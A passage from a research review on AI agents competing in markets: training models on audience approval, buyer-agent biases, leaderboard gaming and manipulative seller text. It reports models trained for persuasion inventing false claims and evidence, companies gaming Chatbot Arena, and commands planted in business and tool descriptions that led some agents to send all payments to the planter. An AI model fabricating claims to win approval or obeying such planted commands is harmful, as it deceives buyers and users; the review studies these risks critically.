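Text addressed to models is still rare on the web as a whole. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page per 100,000 addresses. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. A few templates accounted for most cases, which suggests that copying is common here too. The count covers instructions planted for any purpose, so those that promote products must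 be rarer still.

Undisclosed promotion is much harder to count because it looks like ordinary conversation. Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking accuse companies selling peptides and hormone therapies of covertly posting there to influence AI answers. In response, the moderators banned new posts on both subjects, which also silences honest users. They separately complain about heavy AI use on the forum, so it is unclear whether people or programs wrote the promotional posts.

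Live assistants also recommend dishonest sellers. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked assistants about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. The test does not establish whether the sites' operators had targeted the assistants or had simply built convincing shops.

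A demonstration for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV came closest to what a seller agent might do. China Media Project (2026) reports that an industry insider bought optimisation software on a Chinese shopping site and used it to promote a smartwatch that did not exist. Within hours, the insider had generated false specifications and published AI-written reviews by fictional customers, with endorsements from fictional experts. A popular chatbot soon recommended the watch, and three days later several others did too. A person chose the product and the goal, but AI wrote the reviews. An agent with the same software and an instruction to increase sales could plausibly do the rest itself.

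## Competing for audience approval in feeds, elections and sales

The insider who promoted the imaginary smartwatch meant to deceive people, but a developer could produce a deceptive model by accident, by training it on the text an audience likes best. Likes, votes and purchases show which text the audience preferred, but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) treats this as a basic limitation of training on human preferences, which can reinforce bias as well as quality.

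### Training on the preferred text

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on audience approval in sales, elections and social media. They presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Moloch is an ancient god to whom worshippers supposedly sacrificed children. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the title to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used Moloch as an image for races to the bottom.

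The experiments used two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to write persuasively and stay true to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

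GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography. The characters were unlike typical shoppers; the published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor who is sick of his catchphrase. Each character read two texts about the same source, wrote down some thoughts and picked one text.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the text that most characters preferred, together with the reasoning that the model wrote before it, and discards the other text. Training then minimises

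loss_RFT = −log π(preferred text | source)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the text. Text feedback adds a second task, which is to predict what each of the 20 characters thought about the two texts:

loss_TFB = loss_RFT − λ · Σ log π(thoughts of character i | source, both texts)

El and Zou set λ, the weight of the second task, to 1. The model may learn from the thoughts which part of a pitch appealed, whereas the choice shows only that the pitch won.

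After training, each model competed against its untrained version before the simulated audience. GPT-4o also answered yes-or-no questions, called probes, about every text. The misrepresentation probe covered conduct that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive business practice. The two disinformation probes checked only whether the text contained a number not in the source. Each table cell gives the rate before training, after rejection fine-tuning and after text feedback.

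| Task and measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | 50%, 50.1%, 50.5% | 50%, 56.3%, 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91%, 1.43%, 1.27% | 2.28%, 2.41%, 2.60% |
| Elections: contests won | 50%, 52.4%, 53.0% | 50%, 54.2%, 54.9% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7%, 30.0%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 24.5%, 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70%, 6.97%, 7.23% | 5.08%, 6.41%, 6.41% |
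| Social media: contests won | 50%, 55.4%, 57.5% | 50%, 52.8%, 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66%, 3.97%, 4.79% | 7.78%, 6.64%, 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60%, 1.69%, 1.86% | 0.98%, 1.24%, 1.37% |

Some of the new claims were small. After text feedback, one post about a bombing put the number of dead at 80, although the article reported at least 78. A pitch for a watch case praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention any material. The silicone claim was invented, but it is not deception in the narrow sense because nothing in the description contradicts it.

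### How far the figures support a general trade-off

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures combine two models, since the 4.9% gain in votes is for Llama and the 22.3% rise in disinformation is for Qwen. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, come from one model and one method. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points won against the model's earlier version, not growth in actual sales or votes.

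The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the texts three times. In two of the checks, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the third. One commenter on Language Log complained of "spurious precision", which is a fair criticism of this figure. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much better supported. The number of posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, and the three checks gave nearly the same results.

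The probes were tested on only 20 texts each. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 18 of the 20 for every probe except the one for unsafe acts, where it agreed on 16. Samples that small cannot establish how often a probe raises a false alarm, and when the true rate is around 2%, even rare false alarms can noticeably inflate the measured rate.

False claims can't explain most of the gains in win rate either, unless the probes missed a great many of them. Suppose every pitch that GPT-4o flagged after Llama's text-feedback training won all its contests, when an honest version would have won half. Since GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the pitches, false claims would add 1.3 percentage points to Llama's win rate, which rose by 5.9. By the same calculation, they would explain at most 2.4 of the 7.5 points gained by Qwen's social media posts. Most of the gains must have come from something else, perhaps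 livelier writing. Premise 4 requires flagged texts to have won more often than the rest, but El and Zou do not report whether they did.

Harm also did not always rise with approval. Llama won more contests on social media while its disinformation fell. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models gained at least as much approval on average, but harm rose in only 13 of the 20 combinations of probe, model and training method, compared with 18 for the original characters. Qwen's sales pitches gained almost nothing with the first audience, yet misrepresentation rose by 40%. With the second audience, text feedback raised their win rate by 7.8 points and misrepresentation by only 6%.

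Misrepresentation and populist language rose in every combination with both audiences. In half of these cases, though, the rise in misrepresentation was smaller than the standard deviation across the three checks. The increase in populist language is better supported, but a speech about fighting for the people can be sincere.

El and Zou also had no control like the one in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market. They did not train a model on randomly chosen texts, so training in general may explain some of the changes. *Position* (2026) reports that the same Llama model developed "emergent misalignment", or bad behaviour outside the subject of its training, after fine-tuning on harmless but unusual data, such as unpopular tastes in art and music. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that training on posts by AI agents made a model less truthful, but so did training on the same amount of text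 from Reddit. These comparisons are imperfect because El and Zou trained each model on its own writing, which should change its behaviour less than unfamiliar text would.

The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the result in the simulation. The significance test treated the choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the test overstates the certainty. The participants also had no product data to check the claims against. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the harm.

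They also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media data.

### Persuading a simulated juror

A later experiment, though not a direct replication, found a far larger effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes inventions easier to identify than in a sales pitch. A larger Qwen model played a juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three arguments. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

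reward = juror's final probability − juror's initial probability

This formula did not take truth into account. When the juror started at 10%, 100 steps of reinforcement learning increased the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. The models invented about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards. Both also invented more claims when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

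The prosecutors had no rivals, so the experiment tests training for persuasion rather than competition. The same Qwen model also served as juror and checked the arguments. Still, a rise from one invention to six is much harder to dismiss than three extra pitches in a thousand. Wei and colleagues trained their models more intensively than El and Zou did, and gave them three chances to persuade a sceptical listener. When the juror started at 50%, the smaller model used false information in 73% of cases by the end of training, compared with almost all cases when it started at 10%.

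Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 arguments to find out which tactics worked, adjusting for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts. Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror to change their belief, and false information were among the tactics most closely associated with conviction, but so were some honest tactics, including logical appeals. These are correlations, so they do not establish that false claims won cases. They suggest that training could have increased persuasion by honest means, and that the reward did not favor those means over dishonest ones.

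The models invented some claims without recognizing that they were false. Wei and colleagues took invented claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was true of the case. Later versions accepted more false claims as true, and all versions did worse when asked while they were prosecuting the case. Additional training made the models almost perfect at spotting inventions, but they used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

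Instructions that defined acceptable tactics helped at first, but their effect faded as training continued. Wei and colleagues had more success when they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned tactic. The number of such tactics fell by 55% to 57%, while the juror's shift improved by only 26% to 27%. Training the models first on clean arguments by GPT-5.4-mini reduced misaligned tactics by 61% to 72% and improved the shift by 31% to 49%. A model can therefore become both more persuasive and more honest. But unrestricted training still produced the most persuasive models, so adding the penalty puts a developer at a disadvantage against less careful competitors.

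### Clickbait and quality in a feed

A juror has to hear the prosecutor out, but someone scrolling through a feed can leave. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, examine mathematically how this changes what creators make. In their model, every creator chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of gaming tricks, g, such as misleading headlines or outrage. In the simplest version,

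user's benefit = q − g/t + α

engagement = q + g

creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the value of a post that took no effort, and γ is the cost of a unit of tricks, which is less than the cost of a unit of quality. The feed shows the post with the most engagement among those that would not leave the user worse off than closing the app. The creator of that post receives a prize worth 1.

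Suppose t and α are both 1 and γ is 0.1. A creator can add one unit of tricks, at a cost of 0.1, without driving users away. Each further unit of tricks needs a unit of quality to keep them. A post with 1.5 units of tricks and 0.5 units of quality costs 0.65 and has an engagement of 2. Reaching the same engagement through quality alone would cost 2, twice the prize.

The paper's main result is that if all users have the same tolerance and tricks take effort or money, a post with more tricks has, in equilibrium, at least as much quality as one with fewer. Creators use tricks and quality together, so faking does not simply replace improvement in the way premise 4 might suggest.

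Making tricks require more effort can even reduce quality. In the example, a competitive post needs one more unit of tricks than of quality, so it takes q + 0.1(q + 1) units of effort. No creator will put in more effort than the prize is worth, which limits q to 0.82. If γ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the limit falls to 0.33, because tricks take up more of that effort. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, so that creators waste less effort on learning to game them.

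Users don't necessarily benefit from the extra quality. If tricks take no effort to add, creators keep adding them until users are indifferent between staying and leaving, and users' benefit falls to zero. A feed that picked posts at random would give creators no reason to add tricks, and users would get the baseline value of 1. When users differ in their tolerance for tricks, either kind of feed can be better for them.

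Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between tricks and quality in survey data on tweets from 1,730 people. They measured tricks by how angry a tweet's author seemed and quality by how many likes the tweet got. The rank correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological ones. But likes are a doubtful measure of quality because they are a form of engagement, so the result could simply mean that angry tweets attract more likes.

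The model also assumes that users can judge a post before they consume it. That is reasonable for an irritating headline but not for a false claim about battery life, which a buyer may not catch until weeks later. A creator whose lie goes unnoticed does not have to add quality to keep the audience, so the link between tricks and quality could disappear in the cases that matter most for deception.

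### AI-written text in human feeds

Meta has used real users' clicks to train a model to write ad text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on pairs of past Facebook ads that had the same image and target audience but different text, to predict which text would get more clicks. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to write text that the reward model scored highly, with penalties for length and for straying too far from its original style.

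For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one that only imitated selected ads. The advertisers could use, edit or ignore its suggestions. Those with the click-trained model had a 6.7% higher click-through rate and created 18.5% more ad variations. This is strong evidence that training on audience response works outside a simulation. It also supports premise 2, because Meta used past winning ads as training data and the resulting text went back into the feed.

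The experiment did not test whether the ads became less truthful. Its main outcomes were clicks, views and the number of ads and variations. Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to provide a clear signal. An ad with an exaggerated claim that attracts a click but loses the sale would therefore count as a success.

*Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) reports a larger gain from similar training, but only in predicted engagement. A model trained on the most-liked comments about climate change scored 7.25, compared with 2.20 for one trained on randomly chosen comments. The first model's comments tended to have more detail and more intense rhetoric, which could make them more informative or more misleading.

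People who use AI to compete for engagement also change their methods. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes a contest on a simulated social network in which some participants switched from subtle influence to high-volume spam, and some used language models to "parrot" viral content. Participants generally said that they would refuse to produce false content, but after the contest they reported weaker negative feelings about making or spreading it. Because the participants chose the strategies, the contest shows how engagement rewards can affect people who run agents, rather than agents acting on their own.

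### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote on one another's contributions, much as people do on Reddit. Meta acquired the forum in March, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites. Because agents both produce and judge the content, Moltbook looks like a natural place to observe selection by approval.

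*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts on Moltbook received 96.64% of all upvotes. Attention to individual agents was less concentrated. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

Selection also requires agents to learn from the votes, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *The Moltbook Files* mentions research in which agents moved their content towards patterns that earned upvotes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which covers about 290,000 posts from the site's first days, found that agents adapted little and did not improve in response to feedback. Because upvotes were so concentrated, most agents would have had very little feedback to learn from.

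Much of the activity was not autonomous. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes a security failure which revealed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Anyone with the right access key could also post as an agent. The software behind most of the agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while human prompts can come at any time. To distinguish agents acting alone from those prompted by their operators, Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals between posts by their mean. An account that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25.

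Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and looked autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1 and looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. A 44-hour shutdown provided a check on Li's method, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, as the method would predict if people were operating them closely. But regular timing doesn't prove that an agent chose its own content, since a person can tell it to post an advertisement every four hours. Li found no significant link between an account's timing and its use of promotional language.

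The most famous stories about Moltbook are poor evidence of how agents behave under selection. Posts about conscious machines, a new religion and hostility to humanity drew worldwide attention. Li examined six viral phenomena and traced none to a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that posted at irregular intervals, the site's design had prompted one, and the last was ambiguous. In a coordinated operation, four accounts produced 32% of all comments. The operation fell to 0.5% of activity after the platform intervened.

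Copying was still common, and Li cites a study in which about a third of messages duplicated viral templates. Posts that followed the platform's suggestions received 4.9 times as much engagement as others, so agents could win attention by doing what their instructions recommended. None of these measurements shows whether false posts won more votes than true ones.

### Leaderboards that rank the models themselves

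Audience votes also decide which models look best. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard launched in 2023, a visitor enters a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A model three times as strong as its opponent should win 75% of the votes. Unlike a simple win rate, this measure of strength accounts for how strong the opponents are.

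In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the Arena had let a few companies test several versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and began asking questions after one of those models seemed to appear too rarely.

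Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if nothing has improved. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ, so the company may also find one that is truly better at winning votes. Choosing that version is selection by removal and copying, applied to versions of a model instead of seller agents.

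Companies can also train on the votes and questions. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19% and 20% of the Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 30%. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as the model fitting the Arena rather than improving in general. Practice on real users' questions could also make a model more useful to those users, and win rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

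If voters reward confident or flattering answers, this kind of selection could bring such answers to everyone who uses the winning model. Singh and colleagues measured unequal access and inflated scores. They showed that developers selected models for votes and could also train them for votes, but they did not measure whether the winning models were less truthful.

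## What buyer agents respond to

When an AI agent shops, its choice determines which seller gets paid, so premise 1 holds almost by definition. Premise 3 depends on what influences that choice. A seller gives up money by lowering a price, but any seller can write "our best-selling model" whether or not it is true.

### Position, price and labels in a mock store

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store that shows eight products of one kind, such as mousepads or toothpaste, in two rows of four. An AI agent looks at a screenshot, explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. Between trials, the researchers randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

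They summarised the choices with a standard equation from economics, in which each product j has a score U:

P(agent chooses j) = e^(U_j) / Σ e^(U_k)

The sum runs over all eight products, and each product's score adds up the contributions of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews. A contribution of b multiplies the odds of a sale by e^b. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label contributed 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen would have a 24% chance with the label.

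The equation can also convert the effect of each feature into a price. The table shows how much more a seller could charge after each change without losing sales. A negative figure is the price cut needed to make up for lost sales.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
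| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The largest figures are rough because few of the random price changes doubled a product's price. About 95% left the price between 0.56 and 1.8 times the original.

The preference for the top row favours sellers who seek good positions, for example by buying advertisements, which is not deceptive. An advertisement also carries the "Sponsored" label, which makes agents less likely to choose the product. If the two effects simply combine, as the equation assumes, a sponsored place in the top row still makes up for a 96% higher price with Claude, but only a 4% higher price with Gemini.

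Ratings and reviews are more troubling because a seller can raise its rating by improving the product or by buying fake reviews, and an agent that sees only "4.6 stars" cannot tell which happened. The seller gets the same reward either way, which satisfies premise 3. The "Overall Pick" label is harder to fake as long as the platform controls who gets it.

Instructions changed some of these preferences more than others. Telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly change position effects in Claude or GPT-4.1, and only weakened Gemini's preference for the top row. Also telling them to prioritise price made them three to six times as sensitive to it, though some position bias remained. A user who states a clear preference can therefore shift competition towards something sellers have to deliver.

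Buyer agents still showed position bias when a plain text list replaced the screenshot. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, while Gemini favoured the third. The preferred position can also change between versions of the same model. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, a slight aversion to the top row became a clear preference for it, and one fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share. A model update can therefore make what a seller agent has learned about position useless.

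### What wording can add

Allouah and colleagues also tested how a seller could respond. They gave GPT-4.1 a screenshot of the store, the sales figures and the features of one randomly chosen product, and asked it to write a more appealing title without inventing features. A single rewrite raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

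Rewrites made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of product category and buyer, but a few gains were very large. One desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after a rewrite put the size, material, "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" near the front of its title. The same title gained 5.3 points with Claude and a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini. These gains came from rearranging facts, so a seller agent can do well with these buyers without lying, though the experiment did not test dishonest rewrites for comparison.

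Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what a single sentence is worth. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them. They raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. They took the price difference at that point as the value of the sentence. They balanced the order of the products and which one received the sentence, so neither could distort the result.

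At equal prices, six of the additions each won at least 95% of the choices, so they looked equally powerful. But the extra amount a seller could charge for them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or from 64 cents to $8.56 on a $40 bicycle light. A seller agent that records only wins would miss this difference, but it could find the sentences that earn the most by also experimenting with prices.

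The model has no way to check how many customers chose a product, so a false number should earn the same premium as a true one. This comes close to directly demonstrating premise 3. Honest wording can earn a premium too. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" was worth more than most of the other additions when the rival's listing said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", though both state the same fact.

The prices probably overstate how much such sentences matter in a real shop, where products differ in other ways. For example, "Only a few left in stock" helped a product in these matched pairs, but in Allouah and colleagues' store a similar label had no significant effect with Claude or GPT-4.1 and hurt sales with Gemini. Several of the models Buecheler and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, are also fairly old.

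### The advantage of answering first

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which agents have to ask for offers, unlike the mock store, where every offer is already listed. Each customer's agent receives a request for certain dishes and amenities, such as live music, then searches for restaurants and messages some of them. The restaurants' agents answer questions and propose orders, and the customer's agent pays for one. A second version of the market replaces restaurants with building contractors. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

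Bansal and colleagues measured how well a purchase served the customer as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. An order that fits is worth twice the average price of the requested items. If the dishes cost $11 on average, a suitable meal is worth $22, so buying it for $10 gives a utility of 12. Buying the same meal at a restaurant without the requested live music gives a utility of −10, because fit is 0. Consumer welfare is the sum of utility over all purchases.

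GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare when the search tool gave them the three best-matching businesses. Agents did worse with ordinary keyword search, and longer lists of results lowered welfare further. Going from three results to 100 in the restaurant market reduced welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor offer.

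Agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, they accepted the first of three proposals 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the smallest gap they report is 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors (60% against 13.3%). An agent loses nothing by taking the first offer if the later ones are no better, so these rates do not measure how much better a later offer must be to win.

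This bias favours speed, which is not deceptive but could bring inaccuracy, as brevity did in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market. A restaurant's agent that promises live music without checking tonight's programme will answer sooner than one that checks. The bias also weakens the incentive to improve the product, because a restaurant earns nothing from a better or cheaper meal if the customer has already paid somebody else.

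The researchers also added manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions, including fake awards, fabricated reviews, warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and commands to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though a strongly worded command had some success with Gemini in the restaurant market. Commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send all payments to the business that planted them. Fake awards and false claims of popularity also worked, especially on the two open models.

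A fake award is deception in the strict sense, since the restaurant's own records contradict it. Whether it increases sales depends on which models the customers use. A seller agent that learned from sales to Sonnet 4.5 would have no reason to invent awards, while one that sold mainly to small, cheap models would. A seller who does not know which model will read the description may include the award if it doesn't reduce sales to the models that ignore it.

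### Praise in tool descriptions

In tool registries, each provider describes its own tool. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, edited these descriptions without changing the tools. Some edits made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool up to ten times as often. One edit added a claim that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and an instruction that it "should be called whenever possible".

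If several tools can do a job equally well, an unbiased agent would spread its calls evenly among them. *BiasBusters* (2025) measures bias as the distance from that even split. With K tools, and P_i as the share of calls that tool i receives, the distance is

bias = ½ · Σ |P_i − 1/K|

If one of five tools gets 60% of the calls and the others get 10% each, the bias is 0.4, because 40% of the calls would have to move to make the split even. The same paper distinguishes bias towards certain positions in the list from bias towards certain tools. Shuffling the list counteracts only the position bias. In *Toolflation* (2026), a simulated tool market, buyers see the tools in a new random order for every question, so no seller can keep the top position.

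Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, separated the effect of praise from that of information. In the main experiments, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two tools whose descriptions differed in one respect. The praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", contained no numbers or named capabilities. Adding four kinds of praise at once raised a tool's share of the choices from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini. The gains were smaller on applications that Wang held back for a final test, at 35 points with nano and 31 with mini.

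A precise, checkable specification, such as a forecast resolution of 9 km, helped about as much as a single superlative. In an earlier exploratory test on four models, adding fabricated statistics and endorsements to a description already full of praise lowered the tool's share by 2 points, which could easily be chance. Three of the four models already chose the praised tool nearly every time, so its share had little room to rise. Even so, providers have little reason to risk inventing figures for these models when praise such as "world-class" works just as well.

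Calling a tool "world-class" is manipulation on a strict reading, because it gives the buyer no information, though most advertising does the same. It is not deception, because no data sheet could prove it false. Calling the tool "a favorite among developers" would be deceptive if the provider's own records showed that nobody used it.

Praise sometimes led the models to choose tools that could not do the job. They never chose a tool that covered the wrong country or language, however much praise it had, but they did worse with numbers. When the praised tool's limit was too small for the task, praise raised how often nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%. Comparisons between different units were the hardest. When asked to handle a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in half of the trials without praise and 80% of those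 with it.

Wang tested several remedies. When five models were warned that some tools came from commercial partners, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its behavior, choosing the promoted tool 12 points less often. With a "Sponsored" label, four of the five chose it 26 to 34 points less often. When the tools' limits appeared in separate fields with no sales text, nano chose the capable tool 88% of the time, compared with 49% when the weaker tool's description mixed its limit with praise. The fields helped mainly by reducing the effect of praise, since nano chose the capable tool 84% of the time when the descriptions were ordinary prose without praise.

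As with the ten competing bicycle lights, each provider gains by adding praise whatever its rivals do, although it cannot benefit all of them. Let κ be the factor by which praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection. In a registry of two equal tools, each gets half the calls. A provider that alone adds praise gets κ/(κ + 1) of them, so its gain relative to its fair share is

[κ/(κ + 1) − ½] / ½ = (κ − 1) / (κ + 1)

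Wang estimates κ at about 23 for nano and 10 for mini, which gives gains of 0.92 and 0.82. Adding a sentence of praise is therefore profitable, because it costs almost nothing and would break even at 82% to 92% of the value of a fair share of the traffic.

Once both descriptions contain praise, list order may again determine which tool a model chooses. When the two descriptions were identical, nano and mini chose the first tool about 86% of the time. Order mattered much less when the descriptions gave the models another basis for choosing, and it made no difference to nano's choices when only one tool covered the right country or language. As honest and dishonest descriptions converge on the same phrases, providers may gain more from a better place in the list than from better wording.

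### Which biases have weakened

Buyer agents have improved most clearly at simple comparisons. When one of eight otherwise identical products in Allouah and colleagues' store was 1% cheaper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose it in 64% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed in 0.5%. OpenAI's failure rate fell from 26% with GPT-4o to 9% with GPT-4.1. Some models noticed the lower price but dismissed it as a display error. Better comparisons strengthen selection for honest price cuts, because sellers gain nothing from a discount that the buyer overlooks.

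Position bias also looks weaker in several studies from 2026. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that the fifth hotel on a list was only 3.7 percentage points less likely to be recommended than the first. Most models were nearly neutral, but the older Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports less position bias in most AI agents than in people.

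Buyer agents seem to be less influenced by position when they reason more. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did and depended less on rank when deciding which to open, although they tended to neglect the middle of the list. Position affected their final choices mainly when they ran at low reasoning effort. A company that limits its shopping agent's reasoning to save money may therefore make position more valuable to sellers.

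Newer models still show position bias, and it does not always favour the top. Given two identical tool descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second 79% of the time in Wang's exploratory tests. In a poster on their store experiments, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues include the newer Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview and again find that position effects differ between models, so a seller cannot pick one position that suits every buyer.

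Buyer agents can favour early offers even when they show little bias towards list position. In Bansal and colleagues' market, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among identical restaurants at different places in the search results, but strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Tests that present every option at once may miss such effects. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that the order of evidence affected final answers more when agents searched for and opened documents themselves than when they received everything at the start.

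## Exaggeration by seller agents that were not told to exaggerate

In most of the experiments so far, researchers pushed the text towards persuasion, either by writing the fake awards themselves or by training a model on whatever an audience preferred. A business with a seller agent might instead give an ordinary model a product sheet and ask for more sales. *Toolflation* examines this case in a market where AI agents write the descriptions of software tools and other AI agents choose among them. The results bear mainly on premise 5, that the models' own restraint gives way under competition.

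### A market of real tools

The tools come from the Apify store, an online shop for programs that collect data from websites. The researchers searched it for "amazon" and "instagram" and chose the ten most used tools for each, taking no more than one from any vendor. All ten in the Amazon group present themselves as Amazon data tools, but they do different jobs. Two copy product pages, three copy search results, two copy bestseller lists and two copy reviews. The tenth is a database of contact details for companies that sell on Amazon.

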